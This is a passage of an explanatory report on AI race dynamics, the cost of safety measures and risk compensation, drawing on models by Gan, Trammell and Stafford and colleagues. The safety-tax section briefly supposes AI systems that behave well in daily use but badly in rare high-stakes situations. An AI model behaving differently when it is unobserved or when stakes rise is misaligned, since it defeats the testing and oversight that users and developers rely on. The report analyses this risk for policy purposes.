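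This complicates the case for policies that restrict resources such as computing power. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on the chance of doom once AGI arrives changes sign at the critical number of firms. With few firms, extra resources also leave room for safety work, so restricting them could backfire. The model could also explain why executives ask for regulation while spending billions on the race. A common rule would relieve each firm of the pressure to sacrifice safety, so a firm could want one purely out of self-interest.

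*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by treating AGI as an investment that firms can make now or later. It identifies a "suicide region" in which competition forces firms to deploy as fast as possible even though the expected return is negative.

Not every model of competition produces a race. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, found that firms may deploy too early to gain a first-mover advantage, but may also hold back to learn from what happens to rivals who take the risks first. A forum post, *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, drops the assumption that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. If a loser's misaligned system can also cause one, the only equilibrium can be for both sides to pause.

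Faster safety research doesn't necessarily end the race. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that choose how fast to develop AI while safety research steadily raises the level of capability that is safe. Disaster becomes possible when the leading firm exceeds that level. In a version where the danger grows in proportion to the excess, full-speed racing remains an equilibrium even if the safe level rises almost as fast as capability can. The firms could wait for safety to catch up, but if each expects the other to race, both will race.

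### Gan's racing hurdle

The models so far predict the direction of effects but not their size. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, tries to estimate the size in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). The paper models a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs each choose a fixed share of their computing power to use for capability research. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. If each lab puts 50% into capability research, the takeoff lasts 18 months.

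In Gan's model, danger comes from using an AI system of a given capability and from training a stronger one whose properties nobody knows yet. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces both dangers. A year of research at the baseline rate cuts the danger at every later stage to about 36% of what it would otherwise be. The alignment tax in this model is mostly delay. A lab that slows down reaches each stage with more knowledge but spends more months exposed to the danger at that stage. Slowing down therefore lowers the total danger only if safety research is productive enough, as it is in Gan's baseline.

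Gan adds up the danger over the takeoff as a cumulative hazard H, which gives a chance of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−H). (The e here is the mathematical constant, not enmity.) A 75% chance corresponds to a hazard of about 1.39. Each lab tries to maximise

e^(−H) × e^(−rT) × (Πp + B)

The first factor is the chance that no lab causes a catastrophe, which would wipe out every lab. The second discounts for the T months the lab takes to arrive, at a rate r of 0.25% a month. In the brackets, B is the value of the lab's business if it survives, Π is the extra prize for commercial leadership, and p is the lab's chance of winning that prize. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by e^κ, where κ is 0.075, so a year's head start multiplies them by about 2.5. The prize is half of the industry's final value, a share Gan writes as π.

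Under a common rule, a limit on research that binds every lab, another month of delay slows all the labs equally. No lab's chance of winning the prize changes, so they lose only 0.25% to discounting. Because they decide jointly, they count the whole reduction in hazard, and they accept the month if it lowers the hazard, H, by at least 0.0025, or 0.25% in Gan's units.

A racing lab decides alone. The month costs it the same 0.25% in discounting, plus about 2.5% because its rivals become likelier to win the prize. That makes 2.75%. In return it removes only the hazard that comes from its own research, which is a third of what the industry would remove if all three labs waited. The benefit of a month taken by everyone must therefore be three times as large, about 8.3%, before a single lab will take it. For N labs the hurdle is

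Nr + κ(N − 1)π

and in Gan's baseline it breaks down as follows:

| Part of the racing hurdle | Percent a month |
|---|---|
| Discounting | 0.25 |
| Hazard that other labs bear | 0.50 |
| Contest for the prize | 7.5 |
| Total | 8.3 |

These figures are hundredths of cumulative hazard, not percentage points of risk. When the chance of catastrophe is 75%, reducing cumulative hazard by 0.083 lowers that chance by about two percentage points.

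The last part of the hurdle is a little misleading. If each lab had to count all the hazard its own research adds, the contest would contribute 2.5%, not 7.5%. The remaining five points arise because the labs compete *and* ignore most of the harm. This overlap explains why Gan gets different answers about which force matters more, depending on which one he removes first:

| | Capability research (share of compute) | Takeoff (months) | Chance of catastrophe |
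|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Racing labs that count all the hazard they add | 3.1% | 37 | 33% |
| Separate labs with no contest for the prize | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| Common rule that may delay arrival by at most a year | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |

Gan presents the figures as an illustrative scenario. The 75% is an input from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that labs put half their computing power into research, and then sets the strength of the contest so that they choose to do so. The result is therefore an estimate of how strong the contest must be if labs race that fast, but it isn't evidence that they do. With an input of 25%, the hurdle drops to 1.7% and a common rule lowers the risk from 25% to about 4%.

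If the full-speed takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, 50% research is not an equilibrium however strong the contest is, because slowing down then means more time exposed to very dangerous systems. The 6% figure also requires labs to stop nearly all capability research for years, which no government has come close to imposing. The row with a one-year limit on delay is a more plausible guide to what a common rule might achieve, and there the chance of catastrophe is still close to 50%. Gan also finds that more productive safety research gives labs a reason to speed up, and that restraint by a single lab achieves far less than a common rule.

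### How large the tax is

These models assume that safety measures slow a lab down, but they don't measure by how much. Gan's contest gives a rough idea of how long a delay would matter. If three equally able labs compete, each has a one-third chance of the prize. If one of them delays two months for safety while the others don't, its chance falls from 33% to 30%. A six-month delay lowers it to 24%, and a year's delay to 17%. A lab might well tolerate a delay of two months, but probably not one of a year.

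Evidence from real systems mostly concerns lost performance. In October 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Moonshot had removed cyberattack material from its training data to limit misuse. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that a version trained without those cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks on Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, while the released version solved 81%. By Moonshot's count, a rival open model from DeepSeek scored 85.7%. The cuts therefore put Moonshot behind DeepSeek on that test, as the argument predicts.

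Moonshot does not seem to have lost much else because of it. The released model scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, within a point of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *月之暗面开源Kimi K3.1 Pro，登顶Agent Arena开放权重模型榜* (2026) that, after Moonshot published the weights in November, the model took first place among open-weight models on Agent Arena, which ranks AI agents on more than 17,500 sessions of real work. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the model 93 days behind the best proprietary models in early December, compared with 177 days for Amazon's open-weight Ergo.

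The rankings include only the released version, so they rule out a severe loss of performance from the safety measures but not a small one. The safety gain was also modest, because the model, which scored 81%, is still far better at hacking than its predecessor, which scored 33.3%. Removing the ability entirely might also have removed a good deal of ordinary coding skill.

Researchers have measured the tax more directly for reasoning. They typically define it as the drop in a model's score on general tests after safety training, as *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) does. In *Safety Tax* (2025), training models to reason made them less safe. Training them again on safety examples restored their safety but lowered their accuracy on three reasoning benchmarks, and the set of examples that made them safest also lowered their accuracy the most. The paper calls this trade-off seemingly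 unavoidable, but only when safety training follows reasoning training.

Later methods make models safer with less loss of capability. *ThinkSafe* (2026) has a model generate its own safety examples instead of copying a larger model's, and reports better trade-offs between safety and reasoning on two families of models. *SAVeR²* (2026) aims to make a model safer without reducing its general ability by selecting moderately difficult training examples and rewarding responses using criteria that software can check. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), in its survey of the field, describes another approach, which freezes the parameters most important for reasoning during safety training. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), adding synthetic text to the ordinary training data improved alignment with only a marginal effect on general capabilities.

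Papers disagree about whether safety measures inevitably make models less useful. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the loss as inevitable and concludes that a slight loss remains after mitigation. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) treats the evidence as a reason to measure safety and usefulness together rather than to assume an unavoidable loss. The second reading fits the newer results better, but people who propose a method tend to report the settings in which it does well.

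Sometimes the tax is negative because safety makes a product easier to sell. Jensen and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which few people would buy if they weren't safe. Something similar applies to AI agents. Agent Arena measures steerability, or how well a model changes course when a user corrects it, and Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models on that as well. Customers want a model that does what they ask, so competition gives developers a reason to improve this part of alignment.

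But customers reward only what they can notice. A system that behaves well in daily use but badly in a rare, high-stakes situation would sell just as well as a safe one until that situation arose. The superforecasters who judged Carlsmith's premises thought it more likely than not that alignment would prove much harder than building a misaligned but attractive system. The reasoning benchmarks and the Kimi rankings are weak evidence on that question, because they concern refusing harmful requests and removing dangerous knowledge from current models. Jensen and colleagues also allow for safety becoming more expensive as performance rises, in which case today's small tax would be a poor guide to later ones. The case that the tax will be large therefore rests mainly on expectations about future systems. Measurements of present systems suggest that the tax is small for the measures tested, but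 don't show how large it would be for more thorough ones.

### A trade-off, or one pressure on everything

Even a large tax wouldn't by itself make the conditions for safe AI negatively correlated. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing raises the risk of catastrophe and makes technical safety research less likely to succeed. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that racing would make the United States and China less able to cooperate on safety. If these papers are right, racing damages alignment, careful deployment and government control together, which makes them positively correlated, as in the earlier example of mild and fierce races.

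Uncertainty about the size of the safety tax has a similar effect. The larger the tax turns out to be, the less likely it is that researchers will finish the safety work in time and that companies will be willing to use it.

The tax would produce a negative correlation between alignment and careful deployment only if companies were less likely to deploy carefully once a working method exists. The method's cost is no reason to expect that. Before anyone has solved alignment, the only careful course may be to hold a system back indefinitely. That costs a company far more than a year's delay, so even an expensive method makes caution less costly.

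Being careful trades off against being in front. Soares lists as a requirement either a cautious organisation with a long lead or caution from everyone able to build AGI. Among equally able developers, one that is slowed by safety measures is less likely to lead. If one of three equally able labs is careful, a forecaster who treated care as unrelated to speed would give that lab a 33% chance of winning Gan's prize. If care delays the lab by a year, the chance falls to 17%.

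This trade-off could be hard to see in data on real companies. When teams in the Armstrong model know only their own capability, more capable teams choose more safety and also win. An observer comparing teams would find that safer ones win more often, even though any team could improve its chance of winning by cutting precautions. The high grades of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind on the AI Safety Index are compatible with this pattern, since those companies may be skilled enough to stay ahead despite precautions that slow them down.

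A safety rule that slows every developer equally leaves their relative positions unchanged, so developers can be careful without falling behind. In Gan's model, if every lab finishes a month later, each lab's odds of winning the prize stay the same.

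## The case that developers spend safety gains on riskier systems

If safety measures slow developers down, one remedy is to find more effective and less burdensome ones, but these may not reduce the risk from deployment. A developer with a better safety method can deploy the system it was already planning at lower risk, or deploy a more powerful one at about the same risk as before. Economists use the term *risk compensation* for taking more risk because a safety improvement has made a given action less dangerous.

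Unlike racing pressure, risk compensation creates a trade-off between two of the conditions, because progress on alignment itself makes developers deploy less carefully.

The *offset rate* is the share of a safety gain that is lost because developers change their behaviour. Suppose a new method would cut the risk of disaster from 40% to 20% if developers kept their plans, but they build riskier systems in response and the risk falls only to 30%. The offset rate is then 50%. At 100% the whole gain is lost, and above 100% the risk is higher than it was before the new method.

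### A single lab with no rivals

The economist Philip Trammell (2024), in *Notes on risk compensation*, shows that the effect can be extreme even without competition. In his model, other people have already done an amount S of safety work, and one lab then chooses C, which stands for how capable its AI is and how widely it deploys it. The system either causes an existential catastrophe, which the lab values at 0, or turns out to be safe, which is worth C + k to the lab. The constant k is the value of life without AI, compared with the catastrophe. The chance of survival is e^(−C/S), so it falls with capability and rises with safety work. The lab maximises

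e^(−C/S) × (C + k)

If the lab raises C by a small amount x, the chance of survival shrinks by a fraction x/S, while the value of surviving grows by a fraction x/(C + k). The lab keeps going until the two fractions are equal, which happens when C + k = S. Its choice is therefore

C = S − k

or zero if S is smaller than k. Putting that choice back into the survival formula gives a survival chance of e^−(1 − k/S).

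If k is zero, people at the lab consider life without AI as bad as extinction. The probability of survival is then e^(−1), or 37%, however much safety work anyone does, and the offset rate is 100%. If k is positive, which Trammell considers the more typical case, additional safety work makes survival less likely. For example, if k = 1 and S = 2, the lab chooses C = 1 and survival is 61%. Doubling S to 4 would raise survival to 78% if the lab left C alone, but the lab raises C to 3 and survival drops to 47%, an offset rate of about 180%. Only a lab with a negative k, whose staff would rather risk extinction than live without AI, raises C by little enough for safety work to help.

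The lab is acting rationally given its preferences. Its expected payoff rises from 1.2 to 1.9, so anyone who shared those preferences would welcome the extra safety work. The work backfires only for someone who gives survival more weight than the lab does. Someone who replied to Trammell's post doubted that safety researchers and lab leaders differ much in how they weigh survival, and thought they mainly disagreed about how large the risks are. Trammell expects some difference in preferences, for example between people who care mainly about the next few decades and people who care about the very long run, but he accepts that disagreement about the risks could matter more.

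### Safety work as a cut in the price of capability

Trammell compares the lab to a shopper who buys carrots and potatoes, where carrots stand for capability and potatoes for survival. If S doubles, the lab can have twice as much capability at the same chance of survival, so safety work acts like an advance in carrot farming that lowers the price of carrots. The lab responds by choosing more capability, just as the shopper would buy more carrots.

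Whether the shopper also buys more potatoes depends on how readily she swaps one vegetable for the other. When k is zero, the lab values survival and capability only in combination, and it uses the whole safety gain to increase capability. When k is positive, the lab values survival even without AI. It therefore chooses a high chance of survival and little capability when each increase in capability adds a lot of risk, and switches to more capability and a lower chance of survival as the risk added by each increase falls.

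The exponential formula isn't the only one that gives this kind of result. If the chance of survival is 1 − C²/S and k is zero, the lab always settles on a 67% chance, again regardless of S. The results do depend on the kind of safety work, because an improvement that helps only systems of modest capability doesn't make highly capable ones any safer.

They also depend on there being no limit to what the lab can gain. At any given time, there is presumably a point beyond which more capability costs more than it brings in, even if safety is no concern. Suppose that point is C = 3, with k still equal to 1:

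| Safety work S | Capability, no limit | Survival, no limit | Capability, limit of 3 | Survival, limit of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 1 | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 3 | 47% |
| 8 | 7 | 42% | 3 | 69% |
| 16 | 15 | 39% | 3 | 83% |
| 32 | 31 | 38% | 3 | 91% |

With the limit, survival follows a U-shape. It starts at 100%, because the technology is too dangerous for the lab to use. It falls as safety work makes the lab willing to use more of the technology, and recovers once the lab has all the capability it wants. Survival first drops to 61% at S = 2 and doesn't get back to that level until S = 6.

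Aviation plausibly followed such a path. If planes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, hardly anyone would fly, so fewer people would die in crashes. Once planes were safe enough for wide use, further safety work made each flight much safer, because airlines had little to gain from flying recklessly. The sharp turn at S = 4 appears only because the limit is fixed. Trammell thinks a real developer would approach its limit gradually, so some compensation would always remain.

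### Whether developers are holding back

The main objection to applying this model to AI, raised in the replies to Trammell's post, is that developers compensate only if fear is holding them back. A developer already going as fast as it can has no caution to give up, so it stays at its limit in the table, where doubling S from 4 to 8 raises survival from 47% to 69%. The commenter who made this point saw little such restraint in 2024 and thought there might never be much.

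Trammell largely agreed about 2024, when he judged even the most advanced systems to be neither very capable nor very dangerous. He expects this to change if developers learn to build systems that would bring enormous benefits if they worked but might cause a catastrophe if they didn't. Fear of catastrophe would then lead a developer to build far less capable systems than it otherwise would, and safety work would lead to a much larger increase in capability. He does not claim to know whether the effect will be large for AI.

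If that is right, the trade-off is worst where developers are most careful. Progress on alignment may persuade companies to deploy if they are competent enough to fear the danger, but it can't reduce the caution of companies that already ignore the danger. A strong common factor would therefore not eliminate this trade-off, and could concentrate it in the futures that have the best chance of going well.

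Trammell offers a possible example from AI in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. The method made models more reliable and may have made some labs comfortable releasing more capable ones. But it also made models more useful, which would have encouraged releases even if perceived risk had not changed, so the example is hard to interpret.

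*Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (Wei Dai, 2025) makes a related argument, but treats safety as a set of separate problems instead of a single quantity. Dai calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers understand it well enough that they probably won't allow deployment until it is solved. An illegible problem is one they understand so poorly that they may deploy anyway. Suppose leaders will deploy once the legible problems are solved, which will take six years, and an illegible problem will take five. If extra effort solves the legible problems in four years, leaders will deploy a year before the illegible one is solved. Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems has low or even negative expected value, and that making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it.

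Replies to Dai questioned whether leaders would wait at all. One commenter pointed out that unsolved alignment problems were already visible and that no important decision-maker was moving to halt development. The Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the "MechaHitler" incident involving xAI's chatbot, Grok. If leaders will deploy on the same date whatever remains unsolved, then solving the visible problems does not reduce the time left for hidden ones, and Dai's argument fails. Trammell's argument fails for the same reason when developers are already at full speed. Dai also acknowledges a counterargument, attributed to Paul Christiano, that researchers may have to solve some visible problems before they can make progress on hidden ones.

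### Compensation in a race

Competition gives developers another reason to spend safety gains on riskier systems, because a little more capability may decide who wins. Trammell suggests that this is why risk compensation seems stronger in stock-car racing than in ordinary driving or flying.

GovAI's *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*, an interactive tool from the Centre for the Governance of AI, opens with a puzzling hypothetical scenario in which researchers discover how to align many, but not all, AI systems with little loss of performance. They tell every relevant company and government, yet several years later the systems companies deploy are just as risky as before.

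Modeling Cooperation, the group that built the tool with the political scientist Robert Trager, explains the puzzle with a curve showing the best performance a company can achieve at each level of safety. The breakthrough makes every level of performance safer. A company could keep its performance and take the extra safety, or it could move along the curve to a more powerful, riskier system and gain on its rivals. If every company does the latter, the safety benefit can disappear.

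A safety gain is not lost if companies are already at what Modeling Cooperation calls the performance boundary, where further performance is prohibitively expensive. Safety work may do the most good when companies care little about safety, because they will already be at this boundary. Companies that are somewhat careful can still become more reckless, so only large safety improvements are sure to make them safer overall.

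Modeling Cooperation is more sceptical than Trammell about offset rates above 100%. In its model, a safety improvement increases total risk only if it helps at every level of performance and a particular formula determines who wins the race, a combination the group considers highly unlikely in practice. The first requirement closely resembles the assumption behind Trammell's cut in the price of capability, which he also treats as a special case. Trammell expects compensation to be partial most of the time, because limits on useful capability are common and developers take time to respond.

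States competing over military technology might respond the same way. *Safety Not Guaranteed* concludes that when competitors are not deploying the riskiest technologies, risk compensation will weaken or reverse the benefit of making those technologies safer. The full paper (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022, a preliminary draft) describes a race between two states whose technical knowledge grows by chance over time. In each period a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The most powerful version gives the best chance of winning but the highest chance of a disaster that harms both sides. Winning is worth 0, a disaster is worth −1, and losing is worth −e, where e is enmity.

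Suppose one state starts a step behind, and researchers make the most powerful version safer. With the parameters that Stafford and colleagues use in their charts, the overall chance of disaster works out as follows:

| Chance that one all-out deployment causes a disaster | Overall chance of disaster at enmity 0.3 | Overall chance of disaster at enmity 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4% | 27% |
| 15% | 16% | 16% |

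At the lower level of enmity, a 25% chance of disaster from deploying the most powerful version is enough to stop both states from doing so. They wait, and deploy the weaker version if the state that is behind catches up. If the risk falls to 15%, both deploy the most powerful version immediately, and disaster becomes four times as likely overall. Cutting the risk to 5%, the lowest the example allows, would still leave the overall chance of disaster slightly higher than it was when the risk was 25%. At the higher level of enmity, both states deploy the most powerful version even at 25%, so cutting the risk to 15% makes them safer.

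Safety improvements therefore reliably help only after a technology has reached a certain level of safety, and that level is lower when rivals are more hostile. In this example, they start to help when the danger of an all-out deployment falls below about 17% at enmity 0.3, or about 30% at enmity 0.6. In the model, more enmity never lowers the overall risk and often raises it, so this is not a reason to want hostile rivals. The figures assume that when several outcomes are stable, the states settle on the least dangerous one.

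### Partial compensation in Gan's model

The three racing labs in Gan's takeoff model give back part of a safety gain, but never all of it. Gan makes safety research more productive, so that each month of it adds more knowledge, and calculates the chance of catastrophe with and without a change in the labs' speed:

| Productivity of safety research | Risk if labs keep the same speed | Computing power labs then put into capability research | Risk after they speed up | Offset rate |
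|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 75% | 50% | 75% | – |
| 1.25 times baseline | 63% | 61% | 66% | 26% |
| 1.5 times baseline | 51% | 78% | 59% | 34% |
| 2 times baseline | 32% | 95% | 44% | 29% |

More productive safety research leaves less danger for another month of delay to remove, so the labs wait less. The offset rate falls again when productivity doubles because the labs have reached the limit on how much computing power they can put into capability research. That limit is 95%, since 5% is reserved for safety, and it has the same effect as the limit on capability in Trammell's model.

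Gan's labs also speed up to the 95% ceiling if safety research becomes a quarter less productive, because a month of delay then adds too little safety to be worth the wait. The chance of catastrophe rises to 89%, compared with 86% if they had kept their speed. Withholding safety research to make developers more cautious would therefore have the opposite effect here.

Gan also considers requiring every lab to raise the share of its computing power used for safety from 5% to 25%. This lowers the risk from 75% to 54%, even though the labs take computing power from customers and raise the share for capability research to 75%. If a common rule also limited their speed, the risk would be 4%. Gan applies this to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but sets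 no limit on speed. In the model, it can lower risk by increasing safety effort, but each lab still gains as much from speeding up. The model does not cover how well the audits would work.

Even under a common rule, labs offset part of a safety gain by taking more risk. When safety research becomes 25% more productive, labs that decide jointly raise their capability research from 0.06% to 0.22% of computing power, though their risk still falls from 5.8% to 4.9%.

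Gan's offset rates differ from Trammell's 180% because the two models make different assumptions. Neither author estimated the rate from what developers have done. Trammell's lab can turn any amount of safety into more capability, and it values each addition as highly as the last. Gan's labs benefit only by arriving sooner, and each additional increase in research brings arrival forward by less. Gan's rates also depend on the invented scenario behind the 75%. The models show that a rate above 100% is possible and that competition does not guarantee one.

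### Other reasons a safety measure can disappoint

A safety measure can fail to reduce risk for reasons other than compensation, and the remedies differ. Trammell's formula can illustrate several of them. Each case below starts from S = 2, k = 1 and C = 1, where survival is 61%:

| Mechanism | What changes | Capability the lab chooses | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk compensation | Real safety work doubles | 3 | 47% |
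| Crowding out | Outsiders do the work and the lab stops doing its own | 1 | 61% |
| False confidence | The lab wrongly believes that safety work has doubled | 3 | 22% |
| Moral hazard | Other people bear more of the lab's losses | 2 | 37% |

Crowding out leaves the total amount of safety work unchanged. If an outside group does testing that a lab had planned to do itself, the lab may move its testers to other projects. The lab is no more willing to take risks than before.

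False confidence is the most dangerous case in the table because the lab raises its capability as if it had a safeguard that doesn't exist. Better information would solve this problem, but it would not stop risk compensation, since the lab in Trammell's main example understands the risks perfectly. A lab that always overestimates the amount of safety work done by a factor of two will take more risk at every level of S, but this error doesn't change whether additional work helps or harms.

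Stafford and colleagues point out that moral hazard comes from moving the harm from the decision-maker to someone else, whereas risk compensation comes from making the harm less likely. The last row of the table shows the case of a disaster that the company could survive, after which a government or insurer would pay it 1 unit in Trammell's terms. The system is no safer, but the company has less to lose and takes more risk. Making the company liable for the damage would help, but it wouldn't remove risk compensation, because even a company that pays for all the harm it causes may use a safer method to build something more powerful.

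Safety work might also backfire without leading any company to take more risks. *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy* argues that cautious labs will adopt new safeguards and slow down, while reckless labs ignore them and take the lead. Regulation could fix this problem of uneven adoption.

*AI Safety* (2024), a philosophy paper, compares safety measures to chalk that helps a climber go higher before she falls. If a safety measure only postpones the first serious failure of an AI system that is steadily becoming more powerful, the failure will do more damage when it comes. This argument assumes that the failure will eventually happen. A measure with a good chance of preventing it, or of delaying it long enough to find a permanent solution, could still be well worth having.

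### Which safety work the models favour

Trammell's model supports work that improves the safety of systems developers would deploy anyway more than the safety of those they are holding back. Stafford and colleagues similarly suggest that researchers may do more good by improving a less powerful version of a military technology, so that states choose it over a more dangerous one. But developers already have good reasons to work on the safety of products they are about to release, so outside work on those products is more likely to crowd out their own.

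Combining safety work with a limit on capability avoids the problem more directly. In the one-lab example, doubling S from 2 to 4 lowers survival from 61% to 47%, but if a rule holds C at 1, survival rises to 78%. Such a rule becomes more valuable as safety methods improve, because better methods would tempt the lab to increase capability further.

Evaluations show developers who underestimate the risk how dangerous a system is. Unlike safeguards, they don't make it less risky to add capability. The commenter who questioned how much restraint there was also argued that much technical safety research corrects such underestimates, because it helps people agree on how large the risks are. Agreement matters most when nearly everyone is holding back, since the greatest danger then comes from the one developer who thinks the risk is small. Following Dai's advice to make hidden problems visible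 would also help people agree. An evaluation can still mislead a developer who treats a passing result as proof of safety.

The timing of safety research also matters. Trammell favours work whose benefits arrive long before developers can respond with more powerful systems, because the risk is lower in the meantime. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share small safety advances until they have a larger one, since a small advance may be just enough to persuade a state to deploy. Following this advice is risky because researchers may not know in time whether rivals are already deploying their most powerful systems. If they are, withholding a safety method leaves everyone in more danger for no benefit.

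## The case that a slowdown moves development to less careful actors

A limit on capability only stops the developers it applies to from using safety gains to build more dangerous systems. If one company or country slows down alone, development may move to others that have made no commitments and take fewer precautions. This shift of development or use from restricted actors to unrestricted ones is called *displacement*. If displacement is strong, a government that successfully restrains its own companies lowers the chance that the developers of the most powerful systems will deploy them carefully.

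### How developers and critics of a pause make the argument

Anthropic used this argument to explain a change to its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. The previous policy committed it to reducing the risk from its models to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. In the February 2026 version, Anthropic argued that what matters to society is the total risk from all developers. If one developer paused to add safeguards while others continued without them, the least careful companies "would set the pace", and the careful ones could no longer do useful safety work. The company said this had not happened yet but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

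Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes a similar argument about countries. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that declining to build AI may simply put it "in the hands of authoritarian powers". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly for this reason. Yet in both essays he calls for slower progress. He wants AI companies in democracies to agree, with their governments' help, on safety standards and a limit on speed. He also wants the United States to seek coordination with China while keeping its controls on chip exports.

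In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, AI researcher Nora Belrose (2023) opposed even a global pause. She doubted that governments could ever establish one that achieved its supporters' goals, and thought enforcing it would raise the risk of permanent tyranny. She also expected alignment research to stall during a pause, as plausible but false ideas became orthodoxy with no new evidence to refute them. That would damage alignment even if no development moved to less careful actors. Amodei also thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour, but he considers today's models a rich source of evidence.

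A slowdown could move development or use to less careful actors in several ways. Rivals could catch up with a developer that has slowed down. Researchers and investors could leave for companies or countries with fewer limits. Users could switch to unrestricted models. The evidence for each of these is different, though people often argue as if they were one process.

### What the argument needs

Displacement can reduce the benefit of a slowdown without eliminating it. Suppose a rule targets 100 projects that each carry one unit of risk, and 70 of them stop while 30 move to developers who are twice as dangerous. Total risk falls from 100 units to 60. The rule increases total risk only if more than half of the projects move, or more than a tenth if the other developers are ten times as dangerous.

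A slowdown can backfire by letting a rival take the lead only if a capable rival is close behind and is less careful than the developer that slows down. The restriction must also not hold that rival back, whether through law, a shortage of chips or a lack of new models to copy.

Some evidence supports the claim that the rival is less careful. On the AI Safety Index, the three Chinese companies got much lower grades for risk assessment than Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. But xAI, an American company, scored nearly as badly. If Anthropic slowed down alone, xAI could benefit as easily as DeepSeek. A rule for all American companies would bind xAI too, so the rule's effect on who leads is harder to predict.

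Since 2023, Chinese regulators have required many companies that offer generative AI to the public to pass security assessments and register their algorithms, though these rules mostly concern content and public order. Moonshot accepted a lower score than DeepSeek on a hacking test to limit misuse of its model. Chinese companies' low grades on the index may also partly reflect poor disclosure.

A slowdown is less likely to move development to a rival country if the same events lead both governments to impose limits. Suppose the United States and China each have a 50% chance of imposing strict limits. If their decisions are independent, there is a 25% chance that the United States acts alone. If the same incidents alarm both governments, so that there is a 40% chance that both act and a 40% chance that neither does, the chance that the United States acts alone falls to 10%.

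### Rivals that catch up

There is good evidence that capable rivals are close behind. Mahmood (2026), testifying to a House committee, cited an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. Raschka estimates that Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed by less than half that in December 2026. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months.

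Holding a model back may therefore gain only a little time. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos Preview model from general release because of its hacking ability. According to a joint report by the Republican chairmen of two House committees (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026), an American developer found by September that a new open-weight model from Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, could build complete cyberattack tools at a comparable level. Removing that model's safeguards costs a few thousand dollars in computing power. Others clearly caught up with a developer that held back, but this isn't evidence that holding back made them faster. Five months can also be valuable if defenders use them to repair software.

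The longer a slowdown lasts, the more of a lead it uses up. Amodei thinks that an extra year or two for alignment work could greatly reduce the risk, but that is longer than the average lead of seven months, so the United States would probably lose its lead unless China slowed down too. Most proposed safety rules are much milder. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that concrete safety demands would change America's position in the race by perhaps 1–2%, compared with a tenfold advantage in computing power. According to the post, most people who want a full pause also want China to join it.

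A slowdown also shrinks the lead less if the rival depends on copying. Suppose China is seven months behind and American progress stops for six months. If Chinese developers can keep up their pace without copying, the lead falls to one month. If half of their progress comes from copying American models, they make only three months' progress and the lead falls to four months. If all of their progress comes from copying, they run out of models to copy and never overtake.

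*America First*, a post from 2026, uses this reasoning to suggest that the United States might be able to slow AI progress worldwide without a treaty. It adds that American companies could release new capabilities more slowly while continuing to develop them internally. This would give rivals less to copy and preserve the American lead. The post describes all this as speculation and proposes measuring how much of each foreign model's ability comes from American models.

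The House chairmen give some support to the premise. They write that federal investigations found major Chinese developers using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models and reproduce the models' abilities. But *America First* also credits Chinese laboratories with techniques that American ones have since adopted, so the Chinese laboratories could probably make some progress alone.

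People who worry about displacement often want to slow the rival as well. In an interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei said that evenly matched countries would have "no options", because each would have to fear both an unsafe system and domination by the other. He said a country can stay ahead by accelerating or by holding its adversary back, and favoured export controls because they leave more time for care. In an essay on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power and should avoid helping China catch up. If that lead is real and lasting, it weakens the objection to a short slowdown, because the leading country could slow down and still stay ahead.

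### One lab's restraint in Gan's model

Gan's model of three racing labs makes it possible to compare one lab's restraint with a common rule. Starting from the baseline of 50% research and a 75% risk, Gan fixes one lab's share at a lower level and lets the other two choose theirs:

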